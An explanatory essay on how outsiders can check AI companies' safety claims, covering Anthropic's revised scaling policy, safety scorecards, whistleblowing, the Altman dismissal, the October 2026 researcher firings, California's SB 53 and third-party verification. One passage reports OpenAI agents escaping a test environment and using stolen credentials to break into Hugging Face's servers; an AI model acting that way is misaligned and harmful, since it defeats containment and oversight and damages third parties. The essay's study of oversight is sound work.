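Keeping a promise to stop building more powerful models if precautions fall behind would be a far greater sacrifice for an AI company than giving up a fifth of its computing power. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

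The third version, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't. It publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress toward them. It also promises a risk report every three to six months, with external review in some circumstances.

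Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time a longer laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. Second, US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which had judged the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible".

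Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest precautions would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, and it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. The company says it had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time its promise to pause became hard to keep.

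Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

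If three other companies were about as advanced as Anthropic and one of them were careless, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead and not every competitor would be careful. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but outsiders can't check how seriously it considered doing so. It also acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether either promise applies.

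Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized Anthropic for giving up hard commitments but thought it better to do so openly: "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the levels where the old requirements might have become impossible to meet. If so, it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitments. But the 2023 policy was voluntary and Anthropic could rewrite it at any time, so the policy was not enough evidence to be sure that Anthropic would pause.

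According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if leading companies in several countries stopped together under terms everyone could verify. Neither company had defined what would start or end such a pause.

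A company may still slow down without having promised to. In August 2026, commentators discussed OpenAI's decision to slow some of its development for safety reasons. One of them, quoted by Mowshowitz, was surprised that OpenAI was the first to do so publicly. Weak pledges therefore don't prove that a company will be reckless, but they leave outsiders with less to hold it to.

### How often companies loosen their commitments

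Zhu collected every public version he could find of 12 AI companies' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Companies changed the substance of 306 existing commitments, and 230 of those changes (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. They added 173 new commitments. If those additions also count as changes, the share falls to 48%.

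Companies usually publish some account of each revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu found that 64% of the substantive changes could not be identified from these accounts. The share falls to 30% without the changes that a company mentioned only in general terms, such as by saying that its procedures had changed. Companies were also less open about weakenings, 70% of which could not be identified, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

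Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit in five of its seven revisions, but not in the largest, the February 2026 rewrite. It was open about dropping its promise to pause, but much less open about many smaller changes. Zhu counted 86 substantive changes in the rewrite and could not clearly identify 58 of them from Anthropic's account. One of those 58 was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

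These numbers are less exact than they look. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to classify the commitments and settled disputed cases himself, and no other person classified them independently. When he had two other Claude models classify a sample, their answers often differed from his on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but his overall results moved by just a few points. The count also weights every change equally, so abandoning a promise to pause counts as much as dropping a minor reporting duty.

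### The AI Safety Index

Few people have time to compare hundreds of commitments, so several groups publish scorecards. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, grouped into six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall score.

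| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

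"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for this.

The Future of Life Institute also concluded that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its main evidence was the gap between what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say and what their companies do in business and politics. For example, OpenAI opposed SB 53, a California AI safety law. This shows that a leader's warnings about AI are a poor guide to how the company will lobby. It is weaker evidence about precautions inside the company, because a business can oppose a law and still test its models carefully. The abandoned pledges to pause are stronger evidence for the institute's conclusion.

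The Index is partly a summary of what companies say about themselves. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify these claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also left out some important practices, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

This also means that companies get credit for disclosure. If two companies run the same tests and only one publishes the results, that company will get the better grade. On one indicator, companies get credit for answering the institute's survey. Some credit is fair, since a company that won't answer an easy question gives outsiders a reason to worry. Leaving the information-sharing area out of the average of the published letter grades lowers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by 0.12 to 0.15 points each and doesn't change their order at the top. But disclosure also affects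 the other five areas, because reviewers can only grade what they can see.

Chinese companies may suffer most from this. Voluntary safety policies are common in the United States, whereas Chinese companies tend to respond to laws and government standards, including draft ones. The institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation but let them decide how much credit a company should get for obeying it.

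Reviewers had similar freedom throughout, since the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within an area. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that reviewers agreed a company was mediocre or that they disagreed sharply. Letter grades can also make small differences look important. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. The new edition also had two more indicators and one more reviewer, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI became less careful.

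The publisher, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI companies, also has a reason to show that voluntary efforts are failing. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which is a political position, not a safety practice. Some reviewers are campaigners, including Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode. But the institute publishes the evidence the reviewers saw, so a skeptic can regrade the companies. Someone who thinks humans are unlikely to lose control of AI could ignore the existential safety grades, and Anthropic would still rank first and Mistral last.

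### Scoring companies against their promises

Another way to score companies is to check only whether they kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, most of them in 2023. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had tested its models with outside experts. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team then settled disagreements.

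OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had signed up later than the others, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those 11 may have had good security and not disclosed it, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything.

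Vague promises were a problem here too, and partly explain why the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their answers. Companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without saying what that involved. Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Many companies also got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio because they didn't make models that produce either.

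OpenAI could score 83% here and still get a C from the Future of Life Institute because Wang and colleagues gave credit for evidence that a company had taken a promised step, even a modest one, while the institute's reviewers judged whether companies were doing enough. A company can score well on Wang and colleagues' scorecard by making easy promises and keeping them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies say exactly what would count as keeping a commitment, and suggest that they report publicly after six months on what they have done. For OpenAI's computing pledge, that report would have been due in January 2024, when the Superalignment team still existed and could have disputed the figures.

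## What insiders know, and how it reaches the public

The Superalignment researchers knew they weren't getting the computing power OpenAI had announced. Outsiders learned this only after the team had broken up and some people who knew its work talked to a reporter. Employees are often the first to know that a company's claim is false, but several other groups also inform the public.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

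Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped weak cases, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, which left 216. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. The companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the cases may have involved negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

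In about 30% of cases, the company exposed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the problem in the other 152 cases, with figures from a 2009 manuscript by Dyck and colleagues.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Securities analysts | about 14% |
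| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The securities regulator (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, probably because reporters gain more from exposing a big fraud at a famous company.

The researchers credited each exposure to whoever started it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. But they credited the media only when reporters had found the story themselves, so Carreyrou's article on Theranos, which relied on former employees, would probably count as an employee case. They may still have undercounted employees, because some tip off reporters or regulators in secret.

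Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the fraud cases in healthcare but only 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for regulation and for the number of management layers in each industry's companies. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $46.7 million on average.

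Most of the 27 employee whistleblowers in the sample could not hope for such a reward. The manuscript gives two figures for the share who hid their identity, 45% and 37%. The lower figure, which is 10 people, fits the other percentages better and leaves 17 who gave their names. Of those 17, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud somebody else exposed. Journalists who broke such stories, by contrast, tended to do better in their careers than colleagues in similar jobs.

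Reporters are rewarded for publishing but know less than insiders, who are often punished for talking. Each therefore has a reason to work with the other, as Carreyrou and his sources did.

### Frauds that nobody exposes

A study of exposed frauds leaves out the ones that were never detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many undetected frauds there are by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large listed US companies had been Andersen's clients. After the Enron scandal, new auditors, reporters and short sellers examined these companies unusually closely.

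The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the extra scrutiny. Suppose frauds came to light three times as often at Andersen's former clients as at other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, at most a third of frauds come to light under normal scrutiny, and fewer if the extra scrutiny missed some.

Their best estimate is that about a third of frauds come to light under normal scrutiny, with a range of 24% to 45%. Since roughly 3% of large listed companies were committing frauds that later came to light, they conclude that about 10% commit securities fraud in an average year. This relies on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. Earlier studies support that assumption, but if it is wrong, normal scrutiny catches a larger share of frauds than they estimate.

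Most of the groups in the table would be unlikely to catch an AI company lying about its safety tests. Financial auditors check the accounts rather than safety tests, and short sellers can't easily bet against a private company. Employees and the few other people with a right to internal information, such as directors, are therefore more important.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them but gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and on November 21 OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the new board.

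In the meantime, outsiders could only guess what he had been less than candid about. A popular theory was that the directors had seen an alarming technical breakthrough. One of them, Helen Toner, later denied this.

In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board. The committee's published summary of the findings was only a few paragraphs long.

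According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a "loss of trust" and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but too quickly and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

This leaves open whether Altman misled the directors, though his admirers could read it as clearing him. The lawyers concluded that the board's original announcement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, which means the directors did think he had been less than candid. Conduct can also justify dismissing someone without requiring it. As Fortune (2024) observed, the summary didn't explain what had caused the loss of trust. Outsiders couldn't look for the answer in a full report either, because the investigation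 never produced a written one, according to Tech Brew.

Toner gave her account that May in a podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024) describes in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She accused Altman of years of "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company", and sometimes "outright lying to the board". She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he lied to other directors to try to get her removed after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's.

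That last accusation is hard to reconcile with the impression the summary leaves. Both could be accurate if the directors had no specific fear about a product but no longer believed what Altman told them about precautions. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, answered Toner by citing the WilmerHale review and the large majority of employees who had wanted Altman back, neither of which addresses whether her examples were true.

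### What colleagues had written down

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker*. It drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Dario Amodei, who had left years earlier and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors had taken the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a technology so important to humanity's future.

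OpenAI's charter, as Tech Brew explains it, promised that if another developer came closer to building human-level AI safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. According to Amodei's notes, this promise was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and as the deal closed he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. The charter was public, but only someone who had seen the contract could know that Microsoft might be able to stop OpenAI from keeping that promise. Amodei now runs a competitor to OpenAI, but the contract would settle whether his account is right.

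Altman told the magazine, in a reply also reported by Tech Brew, that his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety. This may explain why some safety researchers distrusted him, but it doesn't address the charge of deception.

Several of the same people soon testified under oath in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* describes a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. When she was asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "Not always". She also said he had undermined her and set executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader.

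Musk's lawyers cited eight witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026). Altman replied on the stand, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI* reports that Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman is honest.

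| Question | Documented or agreed | Alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the board dismiss Altman? | The directors had lost trust in him | Whether he had lied to them |
| Did safety play a part? | WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from product safety concerns | Toner says he misinformed the board about safety processes |
| Did colleagues complain before the dismissal? | Yes, in memos | Whether events happened as the memos describe |
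| Did Microsoft get a veto over the charter's promise? | Amodei's notes say so | What the contract allowed |

It seems very likely that several senior colleagues sincerely distrusted Altman before November 2023 and didn't invent this distrust after losing a power struggle. The public evidence that he deliberately deceived the board is substantial but weaker, because much of it consists of accounts of conversations that outsiders can't examine.

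### Why outsiders waited so long

Toner spoke at length six months after the dismissal, and outsiders first read about Amodei's 2019 notes in 2026. One reason for the delay is that each incident seemed minor when it happened. Toner said on the podcast that Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that it took years for the four directors to conclude they couldn't believe him. An employee who saw one or two incidents would have had little to take to a reporter.

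OpenAI's exit agreements also barred departing employees from disparaging the company, and those who broke the terms could lose equity they had already earned, as Vox revealed in May 2024. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher quoted by Hetzner, wrote that he had signed an agreement that prevented him from revealing that it existed, and that he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

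Such a clause makes silence misleading. If a hundred people leave a company and none criticizes it, outsiders might conclude that its staff had no complaints. They would conclude otherwise if they knew that criticism could cost each person a fortune, but the secrecy kept them from knowing.

Altman confirmed that the provision existed and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called it "one of the few times I've been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI" and said that he hadn't known about it but should have. Even if OpenAI never enforced the provision, the threat of losing equity could still have kept former employees from speaking out.

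Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later worked on *AI 2027*, gave up his equity so that he could speak freely about the company. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of human-level AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. People still at the company had other reasons for caution, since they might want a promotion, or a reference for a job in an industry with few leading employers.

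In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. The signers asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers called the company reckless but offered few details. The complaint was reasonable, though the signers said confidentiality agreements were stopping them. For outsiders, the letter was good evidence that some staff were worried, but it didn't help much in judging how dangerous OpenAI's models were.

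### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI and its safety researchers were in a public dispute again in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites an October 1 *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had fired three of them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

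OpenAI had disclosed in July that a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a report in late August. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company "may have limited an independent audit" of the incident. The subject of what OpenAI's staff told METR was therefore already sensitive.

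The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in a letter published on October 8. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He answered that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

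OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information was involved or what anyone had done with it.

Two weeks later, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it hadn't approved Signal for such use, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed the researchers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company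 suspected them of leaking model designs, and that they deny wrongdoing. It adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which would make any company stricter about leaks.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who have annoyed it. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because careful people use them for ordinary privacy and because they destroy evidence that might have supported either side.

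Knowing how OpenAI treated other employees would help outsiders judge between the two explanations. The researchers' explanation would become more likely if engineers and salespeople had also discussed sensitive work with outsiders on Signal and received only a warning, while OpenAI's would become more likely if it had fired them too. METR could help by saying whether Korbak gave it anything beyond what OpenAI had agreed to share. For now, outsiders know too little to be confident in either explanation.

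The researchers also warned that communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. This could be true even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a rule on what staff may tell evaluators and through which channels.

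An earlier case left outsiders in much the same position. In 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo criticizing the company's security and had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the old board resign. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz stressed that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, and that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

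### How much an insider's word is worth

Insiders can also be wrong or unfair. Toner lost her board seat in the dispute she describes. Amodei and Sutskever both started companies that compete with OpenAI, so they may gain if customers, investors or recruits come to distrust Altman. Former employees in the study by Dyck and colleagues also had mixed motives. Of the cases where the whistleblower was known, 29% also involved a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether the company had retaliated against an honest employee or a dismissed employee was taking revenge.

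Insiders who defend a company also have interests, usually larger ones. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Joshua Achiam, whom Musk's lawyers cross-examined at the trial, acknowledged that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million. Brockman's was worth about $30 billion. The employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023 may have admired him, but many also owned equity that could have lost much of its value if he had left for good. Anyone who discounts Amodei's notes because he runs a competitor should also discount the staff's support for Altman.

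Lawyers give extra weight to a statement against interest, one so damaging to the speaker that a sensible person would make it only if it were true. Altman's admission about the exit agreements is strong evidence that the clause existed. His claim that he hadn't known about the clause deserves less weight because it protected him. By giving up his equity, Kokotajlo showed that he was sincere, but he could still have been mistaken about how close OpenAI was to building human-level AI.

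The same test helps when a company gives two answers. In 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety when it launched the model GPT-4o. Another, unnamed representative admitted that OpenAI had squeezed its safety review into a single week and called this "just not the best way to do it", according to a Verge story republished by techyes. The second statement is more believable because it embarrassed the company. It also includes a length of time that someone could check.

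Dated documents help because people's memories change once they know how a dispute ended. Later events may have influenced Murati's criticism of Altman in court, but she had already complained of "constant panic" and "chaos" in a memo she sent him in 2022. She wrote it for him alone, so she wasn't trying to impress anyone else. However, the passages read at the trial were about how he managed the company, and they don't corroborate her testimony that he was sometimes dishonest.

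Another weakness of a file of complaints is that someone who spends a year collecting examples of a colleague's failings, as Sutskever did, will probably not record the times the colleague was frank. Readers need to know how often Altman dealt honestly with the same people on similar matters, much as they need to know how many honest founders refuse to explain their technology.

Several accusations are much stronger evidence than one only if the accusers are independent. Suppose 10 of every 100 chief executives habitually deceive their colleagues. A former colleague of a deceptive executive calls him dishonest 60% of the time, and a former colleague of an honest one does so 20% of the time, perhaps because of a grudge. If one former colleague of each executive is asked, on average 6 deceptive executives and 18 honest ones will be accused, so an accused executive has a 25% chance of being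 deceptive. That chance rises to 75% if three randomly chosen colleagues independently accuse him, but stays at 25% if two of them are only repeating the third.

Random selection matters because, on the same assumptions, a lawyer who interviewed 40 former colleagues of an honest executive would find, on average, eight who called him dishonest. The eight witnesses Musk's lawyers cited are therefore weaker evidence than the same testimony from eight people picked at random from a staff list. But they included people who had worked very closely with Altman, and some had recorded their complaints years before the lawsuit.

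Finally, insiders see only part of a company. A researcher who was refused computing power may not know what else the company was spending on safety. Toner could say with authority that nobody had told her about ChatGPT before it launched, but she couldn't say with the same authority why. OpenAI had released it as a research preview, and its managers may not have thought it important enough to mention to the board. An insider's account is usually most reliable on what the insider saw and heard, less reliable on what the whole company was doing, and least reliable on other people's motives.

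### What the law protects

The signers of the 2024 letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly cover illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. An employee who thought a model was dangerous might have had no illegal conduct to report.

California has partly closed this gap. Its AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also prohibits contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell those who use it what the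 company is doing in response.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Employees who know of violations have a protected way to report them.

However, the protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department might have to rely on more general laws. It applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to reports made to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. A researcher who gave METR confidential evidence of a danger could be less protected than one who sent the same evidence to the attorney general.

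Federal law helps whistleblowers most when a company deceives investors. The SEC can pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties when those exceed $1 million, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. A false safety claim might qualify if investors relied on it. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was meant to give more direct protection to people who report AI dangers. The European Union's existing whistleblower rules were due to cover violations of its AI Act from August 2026.

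Companies also have their own reporting channels. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors when it published the summary of the WilmerHale review. Senators later asked, in a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, who receives the reports made through OpenAI's channels. A hotline is of little use if its reports go to the executives under suspicion.

Protection alone may not persuade many people to speak. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections the United States adopted in 2002, after Enron, affected how often employees exposed fraud, whereas rewards seemed to work well. SB 53 offers no reward, and its fines are at most $1 million per violation. Even if California paid whistleblowers the 15% to 30% available under the False Claims Act, an employee would get at most $300,000 per violation, while Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth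 over 30 times that amount.

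## Third-party verification: what makes a verifier independent

An employee who knows a safety claim is false may never say so, and outsiders can't force anyone to. A company that wants people to believe its claim can instead give an outsider the access needed to check it.

Third-party verification is a check of a claim by a body that neither makes the claim nor gains when people believe it. Companies often offer something that looks similar. Suppose a company says its water filter removes 99% of the lead from tap water. If a famous chemist praises the filter without testing it, that is an endorsement. If the company's own laboratory tests it, that is self-assessment. If the company hires an outside laboratory but sends it one hand-picked filter and keeps the right to withhold the result, the company is setting the terms of the test. A laboratory verifies the claim if it buys filters from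 ordinary shops, chooses the test water, earns the same fee whatever it finds and publishes the result.

Testing on the company's terms can still catch an honest mistake, but it can be nearly worthless to outsiders if the company is allowed to withhold results. For example, if a filter fails half of all tests, a company that commissions four and publishes only the best result has a 94% chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

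| Question | Answer that weakens the check | Answer that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The company | A regulator, or a lottery among qualified firms |
| Who pays? | The company, for as long as it is satisfied | A common fund, at a fixed fee |
| Who decides what to examine? | The company | The verifier |
| Who decides what to publish? | The company | The verifier, apart from genuine secrets |
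| Who checks the verifier? | Nobody | Someone who repeats some of its measurements |

A verifier can gain from a claim without owning shares in the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that paying an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds doesn't make it independent if it hopes for another contract or needs the company's permission to test the next model. Other industries often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. An evaluator that worked only for the leading AI companies could hardly stay below those levels, since even five equal clients would each supply 20% of its fees.

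### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in September 2018. On June 22, 2020, it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trustee-managed escrow accounts was missing. Its new chief executive, James Freis, said the money had in all probability never existed, according to Central Banking's *German regulator faces questions after Wirecard admits huge possible fraud*. The missing sum exceeded Wirecard's total reported after-tax profit from 2010 to 2018, which was about €1.4 billion based on figures in ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, conducted the review to examine how German authorities had supervised the company's accounts.

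Wirecard said that where it had no license to process card payments, partner companies did the work and shared the fees. It said the customers had contracts with the partners or other intermediaries, not with Wirecard, and that trustees held much of the cash. An auditor who looked only at Wirecard's own records would have found little independent evidence that the customers or the cash existed.

The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. In early 2019 it reported on suspected forged contracts in Singapore. On April 24 it raised doubts about the partner business, citing internal documents in which three partners supplied 95% of Wirecard's 2016 operating profit before depreciation. The next day Wirecard published its 2018 accounts with a clean audit opinion from EY, which had approved its accounts for years.

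Brundage and colleagues use Wirecard to illustrate what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. That explanation fits Wirecard's auditor, EY, poorly, because EY is one of the world's largest accounting firms. However, the staff who work on an audit may depend on one client even if their firm doesn't.

FREP, a panel that examined German listed companies' accounts, also examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had selected by rotation. It concluded in December 2016 that nothing showed them to be incorrect. Wirecard commissioned the law firm Rajah & Tann to investigate the Singapore allegations and then announced the outcome itself, saying that errors had changed its 2017 sales by €1.5 million, or about a thousandth. In October 2019 Wirecard appointed the accounting firm KPMG to investigate further, and FREP decided to wait for KPMG's results before finishing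 its latest examination.

A verifier's findings are much less useful when they reach the public through the company being verified. In March 2020, Wirecard announced that KPMG had so far found no signs of manipulation, and in April it announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence. On the day of the second announcement, KPMG reported that Wirecard couldn't produce the trustees' bank statements needed to confirm a balance of €1 billion. Anyone who relied on Wirecard's announcements would have missed this, the most important fact in KPMG's report.

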